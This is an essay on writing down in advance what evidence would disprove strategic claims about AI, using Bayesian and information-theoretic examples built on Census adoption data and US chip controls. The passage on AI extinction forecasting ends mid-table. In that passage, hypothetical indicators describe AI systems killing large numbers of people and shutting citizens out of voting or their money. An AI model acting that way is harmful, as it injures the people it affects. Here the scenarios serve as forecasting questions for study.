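# Naming in advance what would disprove a strategic claim about AI

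## What a disconfirming indicator is, and what AI strategy claims assert

Governments, companies and foundations that plan around artificial intelligence rely on broad claims about where it is heading, such as that AI progress will accelerate sharply within a few years, or that workplaces will need decades to absorb the technology. A broad claim used in this way is a strategic thesis. Evidence about it arrives over years in test scores, surveys and company accounts, and someone who already holds the thesis can usually read each new item as support.

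Disconfirming indicators are a proposed remedy for that habit. An indicator is any observable event or measurement that bears on whether a thesis is true. It is disconfirming if it is less likely when the thesis is true than when it is false, so seeing it counts against the thesis. The proposal is to write down the indicator, a date and a rule for judging it before the evidence arrives, which scientists call pre-registration.

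### From a vague thesis to a testable entry

Hardly any event could disprove the thesis that AI adoption outside the software industry will stay slow through 2028. Most readers know roughly what it means, but whoever holds it can decide afterwards exactly what its terms meant. "Adoption" might mean that one employee has tried a chatbot, or that a firm has rebuilt its operations. "Slow" might mean slower than enthusiasts hoped.

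A testable entry has five parts: an observation, a threshold, a deadline, a data source and a promised response. The threshold, deadline and data source form the resolution rule, the rule for deciding whether the indicator has occurred.

A forecast that "half of firms will use AI" could have come true already or be years away, depending on how use is measured. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of American businesses reported using AI in the period ending May 3, 2026. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used it. The investor Nathan Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares the Census figure with two others: 55.9% of the businesses in the payment records of the spending platform Ramp paid for an AI product in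 September, and nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey reported regular use in their organisations. These figures can all be correct because they cover different firms and count different things. Even within one survey, the result depends on how firms are weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts use at 18% of firms, or 32% if each firm counts in proportion to its employees.

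The Census survey is a good choice for this thesis because it is nationally representative, reports by sector and repeats every two weeks. In the May figures, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector, which includes software, used AI, compared with around 14% in retail. The threshold could therefore be 40% of retailers using AI by the end of 2028. Reaching it would mean that retail had matched the information sector's spring 2026 level within three years, a lag that is hard to call slow.

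Reaching 40% would take a real change of pace in retail, but some sectors have already climbed as fast. Retail would have to gain about 0.8 percentage points a month. The national rate rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% at the start of October 2026, or about 0.7 points a month, according to Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Health care gained about 0.9 points a month over the same period. Firms' plans offer a second baseline. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that around 9% of firms at the beginning of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use matched this by the end of June. In May 2026, retailers expected to reach only about 17% within six months.

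An entry also needs to specify the exact survey question, because a change in wording could lead to a dispute over the result in 2028. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traced three versions of the Bureau's question. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". The Bureau then asked whether the business used AI in any business function, which raised the reported share from roughly 10% to 18%, according to the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). From October 19, 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", and the share of firms answering "do not know" went up, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026).

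| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Thesis | AI adoption outside the software industry will stay slow through 2028 |
| Observation | US retail businesses report using AI in any business function in the previous two weeks |
| Threshold | At least 40% answer "yes", on average over six consecutive survey rounds; "do not know" does not count as "yes" |
| Deadline | The last round that ends in 2028 |
| Data source | Census Bureau, Business Trends and Outlook Survey, retail trade, each firm counting once, wording of October 19, 2026; a further change of wording voids the entry and calls for a new one |
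| Promised response | The holder lowers belief in the thesis to a figure computed in advance and reopens every plan that assumes slow adoption |

The indicator uses a six-round average to cover the whole panel of 1.2 million businesses. Each round goes to 200,000 of them, and a given business answers only every twelve weeks. The indicator is a tripwire because it has a stated response attached. A planner who has to commit money in 2027 would want an earlier checkpoint with a lower threshold.

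### Why refuting differs from confirming

Karl Popper's *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962) contrasts two sorts of theory. Followers of the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain any behaviour by feelings of inferiority, whether a man drowned a child or died trying to save one. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, by an amount physicists did not otherwise expect, and astronomers could look for the shift during an eclipse. If they had found no shift, the theory would have failed. Popper concluded that confirmations are easy to find and should count only when they come from risky predictions, ones that we would expect to fail if we did not already accept the theory.

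In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census survey results in which AI use among companies with 250 or more employees seemed to slip from around 14% to 12%. Someone who believed that adoption was slow could have counted this as support. Yet under the survey's broader question, AI use in the same group of companies rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. The dip could test the belief only if the person had said beforehand which reading would count against it.

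Popper's advice rests on a point of logic that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* calls the asymmetry between verification and falsification. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan disproves it. Claims that something exists have the opposite asymmetry. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, finding one unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but failing to find any would not prove that they don't.

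Claims about AI take both forms. "Retail use will stay below 40% through 2028" is like the claim about swans, because a single reading of 40% or higher refutes it, but it can't be confirmed until the last reading is in. "AI will one day transform retail" is like the claim about the unicorn, because no disappointing year can refute it. Adding "by the end of 2028" would make it refutable by setting a date by which the transformation must have happened. Popper made the same demand in a footnote, writing that criteria of refutation "have to be laid down beforehand".

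### Blaming something else

In practice, a failed prediction may not show which assumption was wrong. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the example of Newton's theory that light consists of particles, which physicists had used to predict that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found the reverse. Duhem pointed out that physicists had derived the prediction from the particle hypothesis together with others, such as hypotheses about the forces that water exerts on the particles. The experiment showed that at least one of these hypotheses was wrong, but not which one. Duhem limited the argument to physics, but later philosophers applied it to every field of inquiry, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts.

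If surveyed AI adoption in retail reaches 40%, someone who holds the slow-adoption thesis can reply that respondents ticked "yes" because someone once asked a chatbot for a slogan, or that firms keen on AI answer surveys more often. Each reply is a rescue, meaning an added assumption that lets a thesis survive evidence against it.

Some rescues are correct. Suppose that in mid-2025 someone had predicted that the national rate would stay under 15% for the rest of the year. The November reading of 17.3% broke the prediction, but the Bureau had just broadened the question, and blaming the question was the sensible response. Popper's test for telling such cases from excuses, as the Internet Encyclopedia sets it out, is whether the added assumption yields new predictions that could themselves fail. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws implied, astronomers assumed an unseen planet,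 calculated where it had to be, and found Neptune in 1846. They tried the same move for Mercury, with a planet named Vulcan, and no such planet turned up. Both rescues were legitimate, including the false one, because both told astronomers where to look. Popper's example of an illegitimate rescue was the way Marxists explained the survival of capitalism by the work of counter-revolutionaries, without saying which acts they meant or what to expect next. (Imre Lakatos later extended this test from single rescues to whole research programmes.)

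The same test applies to the rewording of the Census question. If only the wording had changed, growth should have returned to its old pace after the one-off jump. Under the old question, the rate rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, or roughly a quarter of a point a month, and under the new one it rose nearly three times as fast. The rewording therefore explains the jump but not the later climb, unless the broader question also picks up a faster-growing kind of use. That further assumption needs its own entry, with a threshold and a date.

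### How far belief should move

Planners seldom get an outright refutation, so they need to know how much an observation should lower their confidence in a claim. They can calculate this with Bayes's rule, whose simplest form uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the posterior odds as the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

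Suppose, for illustration, that the holder gives the slow-adoption thesis a 60% chance of being true. The holder also judges that retail use would reach 40% by the deadline with probability 0.1 if the thesis is true and 0.5 if it is false. The 0.5 has to average over every way the thesis could be false, from slightly faster adoption to very rapid adoption.

- Retail reaches 40%. The prior odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The posterior odds are 0.3, a probability of about 23%.
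- Retail does not reach 40% by the deadline. The likelihood ratio is now 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The posterior odds are 2.7, a probability of about 73%.

The fall is much larger than the rise, but less likely. The chance of seeing the observation is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26, which leaves 0.74 for not seeing it. Weighting each result by its chance gives 0.26 × 23% + 0.74 × 73%, which equals the starting 60%.

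Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, derives the general rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that the average of the possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the present belief. So if one of two outcomes would raise confidence, the other must lower it. Yudkowsky takes his illustration from Friedrich Spee, a priest who in 1631 described the reasoning at witch trials. A wicked life proved guilt, and so did a virtuous one, since witches were said to pretend to virtue. But if neither finding could lower belief in guilt, neither could raise it, because two numbers cannot average 60% if one is above 60% and neither is below it. Likewise, if no observation could lower confidence in a strategic thesis, its holder cannot claim any observation as support.

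The arithmetic also shows that excusing a bad result in advance reduces the support a thesis can gain from a good one. Suppose the holder, wary of the chatbot slogans, concedes in advance that retail might well reach 40% even if the thesis is true, and raises the probability of that from 0.1 to 0.4. Seeing the observation now lowers belief only to about 55%, but not seeing it raises belief only to about 64%, instead of 73%. An excuse made afterwards appears to have no such drawback, which is a good reason to write the two probabilities into the entry.

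### Capability, adoption and competition

The retail entry tests a claim about adoption and would be a poor test of most other claims about AI. Claims about capability concern what systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them, so they need tests of performance. *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), an essay written when GPT-4 was new, argues that such a test should be clearly defined, bear on real impact, measure the skill in question directly and resist trick solutions. GPT-4 could pass the bar exam while lacking skills that legal practice requires, so the exam was a weak indicator for any thesis about lawyers. The essay also describes a problem with tracking the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI system can handle. Once AI can handle a request, someone will use it to do so and the request will disappear from the list, so the share stays near zero however good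 the systems become. An indicator that reads the same whether the thesis is true or false has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and provides almost no evidence either way.

Testing claims about adoption requires surveys or payment records, and these claims can concern how many firms use AI, how much they use it, or what effect it has. Yotzov and colleagues found wide use, but the executives they surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. That survey could be cited to support both a prediction that most firms would adopt AI and a prediction that it would change little so far.

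Claims about competition concern who leads, so testing them requires figures for each competitor rather than a total. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) breaks the Ramp payment data down by provider. OpenAI's share of paying businesses levelled off after rising through most of 2025, while Anthropic's kept growing until it had the largest share in the index. Those series could test a thesis about rivalry between the two companies. They would be a poor test of one about Google, because they leave out free tools such as its Gemini. A thesis about countries, for example that Chinese laboratories will catch up with American ones by 2028, needs different data, such as scores for both countries' best models on the same tests at the same dates.

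People who accept this still disagree about how to apply it. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* offers intelligence analysts' methods as a way to cope with the limits of the human mind. These analysts would first list the observations that would refute a claim, then look for them. Probabilistic forecasters would give refutation no priority and would choose the questions they expect to change belief most in either direction. Others object that no near-term event can refute a thesis about decades, because such a thesis implies too little about the next two or three years.

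## The intelligence analyst's case: list the refuting observations first

Intelligence analysts have to make judgments from incomplete evidence, and somebody may be hiding the rest. Their case for listing refuting observations early starts with how people form opinions. *Keeping an Open Mind*, a chapter in a book by the CIA officer Richards Heuer, compares memory to a huge spider's web. An analyst who often connects the same points wears a path between them, which eventually becomes a rut. Information near the path comes to mind more easily than information far from it. The expectations that build up this way are a mind-set, which forms quickly and then resists change.

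Analysts need mind-sets to do their jobs. The CIA article *Combating Mindset* points out that the agency pays analysts to have a view on which events are more likely before they read the day's reports, and that views built on long study are usually right. Because they are usually right, analysts find it hard to notice when one is wrong, as in 1973, when Israeli analysts thought Egypt's preparations for war were an exercise.

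*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) reports that analysts usually pick the most likely explanation, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop if it does. They nearly always find plenty of support, because most of the same evidence would fit other explanations too. An analyst who has already listed what each explanation predicts can't reclassify an inconvenient report when it arrives.

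The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) calls disproof a "hard doctrine" and suggests that analysts resist it because, when two of them explain the same event differently, at least one must be partly wrong. The primer takes its remedy from the geologist T.C. Chamberlin, who wrote in 1897 that people feel a parent's affection for their own theories and start pressing the facts to fit them. He advised keeping several hypotheses going at once, so that no single one becomes the favourite.

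### A separate list for each hypothesis

The CIA builds that advice into a technique its primer calls "indicators or signposts of change". Analysts first write down a set of competing hypotheses or scenarios. For each one, they make a separate list of the activities, statements or events they would expect if it were true. They review the lists at regular intervals, note what has changed and update the entries. Finally, they judge which hypothesis is doing best by how many of its indicators have changed.

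A chart in *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides from Pherson Associates, illustrates regular review by tracking the risk of political upheaval in Zambia each quarter from 1984 to 1986. Each row is an indicator, such as food shortages, inflation, strikes and riots, or rumours of a coup, and each cell records how worried the analysts were about it that quarter. The chart shows strikes and riots getting worse while other indicators hardly change. An analyst who relied on memory would have had to reconstruct that history after the trouble started, knowing how it turned out.

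Heuer adds that analysts should ask what they would expect *not* to see if a hypothesis were true. People overlook what is missing from reports. When an attack seems possible, the preparations an enemy has not made may matter more than the ones it has. For a claim about AI, a list of what should not happen if it is true is often more useful than a list of what should, because a broad thesis is usually compatible with much of what does happen.

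### The standing lists of the Cold War

American intelligence agencies had been keeping lists of this kind since about 1948, as Grabo (2002) recounts in *Anticipating Surprise*. Cynthia Grabo was a government analyst from 1942 to 1980 and spent most of those years on strategic warning, which means giving notice of an attack before it begins. The lists set out what the Soviet Union might do before starting a war. A list could have a dozen entries for separate steps in mobilisation, which a layman might have written as a single item.

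Compilers started with what any country has to do before it attacks, such as supplying and alerting its troops. They added what they knew of the enemy's military doctrine and its behaviour in recent crises. They learned most from real crises, and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 led to several refinements.

The agencies once also sorted indicators by how long before an attack each should appear, but they mostly gave this up. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August had moved to the border on 7–8 May and waited there more than three months. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet army made all its preparations in a few days. The last preparations are also among the least likely to come to light in time, despite a widely held belief, described in Grabo's *Strategic Warning*, that evidence improves as an attack gets closer. Anyone who attaches a deadline to an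 indicator has the same difficulty, because they may be right about the direction of events and wrong about the date.

Grabo thought the lists were of limited use. Even a major crisis would involve only a small fraction of the actions on a list, and intelligence collectors would observe even fewer. Field officers kept the list in a safe and seldom looked at it. The people who wrote it may have gained the most, since they had to work out step by step what an enemy would do. "The mere ticking off of items", Grabo wrote, had never produced a warning. This is hard to reconcile with the CIA's advice to go by the number of changed indicators. Ten signs that fit both an invasion and a large exercise are weaker evidence of an invasion than one sign that fits only an invasion.

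### Testing whether an indicator tells hypotheses apart

Evidence is diagnostic if it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under its rivals. Heuer's example is a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. When an analyst lists evidence for only one hypothesis, every item looks relevant, even if it is about as likely under the rivals. Soviet intelligence made such a list in the 1980s for Operation RYAN, which searched for signs of an American nuclear attack, though the United States was not planning one.

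Ramsey and Boerner's *A Study in Indications Methodology* was an early attempt to measure how well indicators discriminate between hypotheses. The National Indications Center, where Grabo worked, had a list of 123 indicators of Soviet-bloc hostility. Ramsey and Boerner asked five people with experience of warning to rate 28 of them against each of seven hypotheses, from a premeditated surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. A rating of +2 meant strong support for the hypothesis and −2 meant strong evidence against it.

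They then averaged the ratings for eight of the indicators and compared the profiles. Limited war and guerrilla warfare had very similar profiles, so these eight indicators could hardly separate them. Two indicators did help separate general war from limited war: an expansion of submarine operations and a sudden shift to softer propaganda. Softer propaganda sounds reassuring but could be an attempt to get the United States to lower its guard.

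The raters disagreed badly about some indicators. When Ramsey and Boerner asked for their reasons, they found that some raters had understood the hypotheses differently. Much of the disagreement disappeared once they had settled what the terms meant, so Ramsey and Boerner broke every hypothesis into seven parts, including who attacks, whom they attack, and with which forces and weapons.

Pherson Associates, the firm of Heuer's later co-author Randolph Pherson, offers a simpler version called the Indicators Validator. Analysts write mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a grid and the indicators for each scenario down the side. They rate every indicator against every scenario on a five-point scale from "highly likely to appear" to "highly unlikely". An indicator will be likely in the scenario that suggested it, so the useful ratings are those for the other scenarios. Analysts then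 move the indicators that best separate the scenarios to the top and drop those with few "unlikely" ratings.

In one of the firm's own examples, the signs that a single gang has taken over a district include a fall in reports of violence between gangs. But violence would also fall if the police were winning. The indicator becomes informative when it appears with another from the list, such as shopkeepers reporting that they all pay protection money to the same gang.

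Pherson Associates also asks that an indicator be observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. A stable indicator measures the same thing over time. The Census Bureau's question about AI is not very stable, because it had three wordings in about a year. Words like "nervous" and "abnormal" are not useful in an indicator until somebody defines them.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's best-known procedure, analysis of competing hypotheses, applies the same test to evidence that analysts already have. Heuer called it "proven", but later experiments gave reason to doubt that. The procedure has eight steps, and analysts do most of the work in a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Evidence here includes assumptions and things that are conspicuously absent.

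Analysts fill in the matrix one row at a time, marking whether each item is consistent with, inconsistent with, or irrelevant to each hypothesis. This goes against the natural habit of starting with a preferred hypothesis and collecting everything that supports it. Analysts then remove the rows that fit every hypothesis and keep a separate record of them. They read down the columns only after that.

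The analysts score each column by its inconsistencies. The leading hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it, even if others have more in their favour, because evidence consistent with one hypothesis may be equally consistent with a rival. The analysts then ask how much the result depends on a few items of evidence, and what would happen if those items were wrong. They report the likelihood of every hypothesis, not just the leading one, and name indicators, which are future events that would show things taking a different course.

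Heuer illustrates the matrix with invented evidence on a real question from 1993, whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters. A public statement by Saddam Hussein fits every hypothesis, since he might say one thing and do another. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents help distinguish between the hypotheses, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning something. The strongest item against "Iraq will not retaliate" is an assumption, that Saddam would lose too much face by doing nothing. An analyst who left assumptions out of the matrix would not see how much the conclusion depended on this one.

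### A worked matrix: do chip controls keep Chinese developers behind?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them to China, though it has changed the rules several times. Developers need many of these chips to train and run the strongest models. Many plans in Washington and at American companies depend on the claim that the controls keep Chinese AI developers behind.

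This is really two claims, that Chinese developers are behind and that the controls are the main reason. It therefore has at least two rivals:

- *Other causes.* Chinese developers are behind mainly for reasons such as less money or a later start, and would be about as far behind without the controls.
- *Workaround.* They have made up for the missing chips, through more efficient methods or through Chinese, smuggled or rented chips, and any lag that remains is small and closing.

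The matrix below takes five observations from late 2026. C stands for consistent and I for inconsistent.

| Observation | Controls | Other causes | Workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind | C | C | I |
| Alibaba claims that its new flagship model rivals those of OpenAI and Anthropic | C | C | C |
| American companies are building products on Chinese models | C | C | C |
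| Moonshot's latest model far outscores its predecessor on a hacking test | C | C | C |
| Amazon, which can buy chips freely, releases an open-weight model that trails Moonshot's on two coding tests | I | C | C |

Three of the five rows have to be deleted, although all three made news. Alibaba made its claim for Qwen4-Max in mid-November, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). A company launching a product would say much the same under any of the hypotheses, so the claim helps as little in choosing between them as Saddam's statement did.

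Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor all use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports a congressional finding that such models appeal because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. A model can be some months behind the best and still be good enough for a customer-service desk, so this adoption doesn't prove that the controls have failed, though people often cite it as proof.

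Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. It scored 81% on a hacking test, up from 33% for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That is fast progress, but the thesis is about the gap between Chinese and American developers, which can stay the same while both improve quickly.

The remaining two rows are diagnostic in different ways. A lag of some months counts against the workaround hypothesis, but does not help show whether the controls or something else caused it. Yet supporters of the controls mention this observation most naturally, because it agrees with what they believe.

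If chips are the main constraint, as the thesis holds, we should not see a company with unrestricted access to them trail one without it. Yet Amazon's model, Ergo, trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

The controls and the workaround each have one inconsistency, and other causes have none. This result is weak evidence because Amazon was aiming for a fast, cheap model, so Ergo may not show what the company could do with all its chips. Without the Ergo row, the thesis and the "other causes" hypothesis have identical columns. Five prominent facts about Chinese AI therefore do little to identify the cause.

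In one technique from the Defense Intelligence Agency's primer, analysts draw a scenario as a chain of events, number the links, and write down the evidence that would disprove each one. The thesis depends on two links. The first is that the controls leave Chinese developers with much less computing power, and the second is that this shortage makes their models worse. All five rows concern the models, so they don't test the first link. To test it, an analyst would need estimates of the chips in Chinese data centres, including those that arrived illegally, and of the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

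Both diagnostic rows can become indicators with dates. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis that could settle both. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on that index on 3 December. The lag on any given day is the time since an American model first reached that day's best Chinese score. The probabilities are illustrative.

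| Part | The lag halves | The open-weight lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Chinese developers close much of the distance to the American frontier | No developer outside China overtakes the best Chinese open-weight model |
| Threshold | Average month-end lag for July–December 2027 is at most half that for July–December 2026 | A Chinese model ranks first among open-weight models at the end of all four quarters of 2027 |
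| Deadline | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
| Data source | Artificial Analysis index, all scores recalculated on one version | The same |
| Probability if the controls are the main cause | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Probability if other causes are | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Probability if there is a workaround | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Promised response | Reopen plans that assume a lasting American lead | Reopen plans that credit the controls with the lead |

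Heuer allows analysts to put probabilities in the cells instead of letters, and here the probabilities show how strongly each indicator would favor one explanation over another. A halving of the lag would be strong evidence for a workaround, but wouldn't change the relative odds of the chip thesis and "other causes". A lasting lead in open-weight models would change those odds moderately, because it is half as likely under the thesis as under "other causes". Someone who had thought the two equally likely would then give the thesis one chance in three against "other causes". The probability of such a lead under the thesis can't go much below 0.3, because the leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and may never compete in open-weight models.

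Both entries no longer apply if Washington lifts the controls. Lifting them would allow a better test, because the lag should then shrink if chips were the main cause and barely change otherwise.

### What the analyst still has to decide

A matrix can only compare the hypotheses that somebody thought of. Heuer cites research showing that people are poor at generating hypotheses, and recommends bringing together analysts with different backgrounds. He also warns that more than seven hypotheses may be unmanageable. The export-control matrix leaves out at least one serious hypothesis: that the controls slow Chinese developers now but push China to build a chip industry that will later free it from the controls. If so, the lag could persist through 2027 and plans that rely on it could still fail. The columns also present causes as alternatives when they may work together. If chips and money each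 account for half the lag, neither "controls" nor "other causes" is right, and an analyst would have to reword both columns.

The choice of threshold is just as open. No theory supports requiring the lag to halve rather than fall by a third or disappear. A supporter of the controls could require Chinese developers to take the lead outright, which would make the thesis very safe for a year, and the entry would look just as rigorous. Averaging over six months addresses a smaller problem, since a single release can change the lag by months overnight.

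Deception is harder to deal with, and Grabo's cases show how much an adversary can hide. In 1962 the Soviet Union moved thousands of combat troops and the equipment of missile regiments to Cuba, and no rumour of it reached the West from inside the country. In August 1961 East Germany closed the sector border in Berlin almost in front of Western patrols, in the place where Western intelligence thought its sources were best. Earlier evidence had pointed to a milder measure. Not seeing an expected event counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that somebody would have noticed the event if it had happened. Ramsey and Boerner acknowledged that their ratings took no account of how likely each action was to be detected.

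The evidence on chips has the same weakness. A developer that trained a model on smuggled chips has good reason to credit clever engineering instead, and its published account would then support the wrong version of the workaround hypothesis. American laboratories have stronger models than the ones they release, so a public index may understate their lead. Pherson Associates warns that targets learn an analyst's indicators and adapt. If the Artificial Analysis index became the accepted measure of whether the controls work, developers on both sides would have a motive to train their models to score well on it.

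Heuer advises analysts to keep deception on the list of hypotheses until a systematic search has failed to find it, because competent deceivers leave little evidence. But if no lack of evidence can count against a suspicion of deception, analysts can use it to protect whatever they already believe, so the suspicion needs refuting observations of its own. For hidden chips, analysts could check customs records, grey-market prices and the electricity use of known data centres, and set a date by which finding nothing unusual would count against the suspicion.

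## The forecaster's case: weigh each observation by how far it should move you

Probabilistic forecasters, who state their expectations as numbers and score them against outcomes, accept listing observations in advance but object to treating the result as conclusive. If retail AI use reaches 40% by the end of 2028, belief in the slow-adoption thesis falls from 60% to about 23%. A planner who then rejects the thesis is discarding a claim that still has nearly one chance in four of being true. Heuer's matrix has a similar weakness when analysts fill it with letters, because "inconsistent" covers everything from mildly surprising to almost impossible.

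A verdict also depends heavily on where the threshold falls. If retail use peaks at 39.5%, the entry counts as a miss and belief rises to 73%, although a peak that high should worry anyone who expected slow adoption. A forecaster would divide the scale more finely. Suppose the holder thinks that, if the thesis is true, retail use has a 60% chance of peaking below 25%, a 30% chance of peaking between 25% and 40%, and a 10% chance of reaching 40%. If the thesis is false, the chances are 20%, 30% and 50%. A peak below 25% raises belief to 82%, one between 25% and 40% leaves it at 60%, and one of 40% or more lowers it to 23%.

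The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments identified unusually accurate "superforecasters", has long argued for this approach. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, he suggested that it turn its long-term expectations into "Bayesian question clusters", sets of near-term predictions that should come true if the world is on the expected path. In *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious About Keeping Score?*, Tetlock (2016) sketched a cluster for the thesis that AI would drive a fourth industrial revolution. It included driverless Uber cars in Las Vegas in 2017, a robotics industry worth more than $155 billion in 2020, and the automation of half of accounting jobs by 2020. Each prediction could shift belief in the thesis without settling it. In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Atanasov, Tetlock and colleagues (2020) found that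 people who update in small increments forecast better, which is some evidence that gradual revision works.

### How much an indicator can be expected to teach

Planners can follow only a few indicators, and they have to choose them before knowing which will occur. The likelihood ratio is a poor guide to that choice because, as Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CruxBench*, measures based on it leave out how likely the event is to happen. Forecasters prefer mutual information, which measures how much they expect the indicator to reduce their uncertainty about the thesis.

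They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. For a claim with probability p, the entropy is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. Mutual information is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result is known, with each result weighted by its probability. For the retail entry:

- At 60%, the entropy is 0.971 bits.
- If retail reaches 40% (a 26% chance), belief falls to 23% and the entropy is 0.779 bits.
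- If it does not (a 74% chance), belief rises to 73% and the entropy is 0.842 bits.
- The average afterwards is 0.26 × 0.779 + 0.74 × 0.842 = 0.826 bits, so the mutual information is 0.971 − 0.826 = 0.145 bits.

The entry should therefore remove about 15% of the holder's uncertainty. Splitting the scale into three bands raises the figure to 0.176 bits.

A more dramatic event would be one of America's ten largest retailers dismissing its head-office staff and giving their work to AI by the end of 2028. Suppose this has a probability of 0.001 if the thesis is true and 0.02 if it is false.

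| Indicator | Probability if thesis true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Chance of seeing it | Belief if seen | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail reaches 40% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 26% | 23% | 0.145 bits |
| Top retailer replaces its head office | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.9% | 7% | 0.008 bits |
| Retail reaches 40%, with the excuse conceded | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 44% | 55% | 0.007 bits |

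The head-office event has a likelihood ratio four times as strong as the retail reading's and would nearly refute the thesis. But the holder will almost certainly never see it, and not seeing it raises their belief only from 60% to 60.5%. Allowing the chatbot-slogan excuse in advance, as in the last row, removes about 95% of what the holder could have learned from the retail entry.

Bits measure how much a forecaster learns from an observation, but not what is at stake. A landlord whose tenants are retail head offices should still keep the dramatic event as a tripwire, because watching for it takes almost no effort and missing it could be ruinous.

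### Building a conditional tree

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find high-information indicators for a thesis about the distant future. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) took as their "ultimate question" whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000. A conditional tree starts with today's probability for that question. It branches on whether an indicator occurs, and may branch again on a later indicator, whose probability assumes the earlier result. Each branch ends in a revised probability of extinction.

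The team interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and related risks for about an hour each. After giving a starting probability, participants brainstormed events that they thought had at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and that would raise their estimate a lot. They chose the best one and said what their estimate would become if it happened. Then they usually repeated the exercise for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

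Question writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. One expert worried that AI could deny many people control of their own lives, as a blacklist might. The resulting question listed five ways this could happen by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a democracy from taking part in a national election. The writers also adjusted thresholds that would have made an answer nearly certain, because people would learn little from the result.

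Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The team used those judgments, along with other judgments, to choose a shorter list, then asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each remaining question. For each one, they gave the probability of the indicator and the probability of extinction if it occurred. The probability of extinction if it did *not* occur can then be calculated. The survey checked answers for coherence, because the chance of both the indicator and extinction can't exceed the chance of extinction. Many forecasters broke this rule at first.

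McCaslin and colleagues scored each question with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new belief p′ lies from the old belief p. In bits, it is p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)). For the retail entry, this is 0.408 bits if the threshold is reached and 0.053 if it is not. The probability-weighted average is again 0.145, because the expected divergence equals the mutual information. The team then divided each person's scores by the entropy of that person's starting belief. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% starts with little uncertainty for new evidence to remove, and the division makes their scores comparable with those of someone who starts at 20%.

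For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten AI questions that were popular on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

| Indicator | Origin | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and experts judge the response ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of voting, travel, their money or similar | Interviews | 3.55% |
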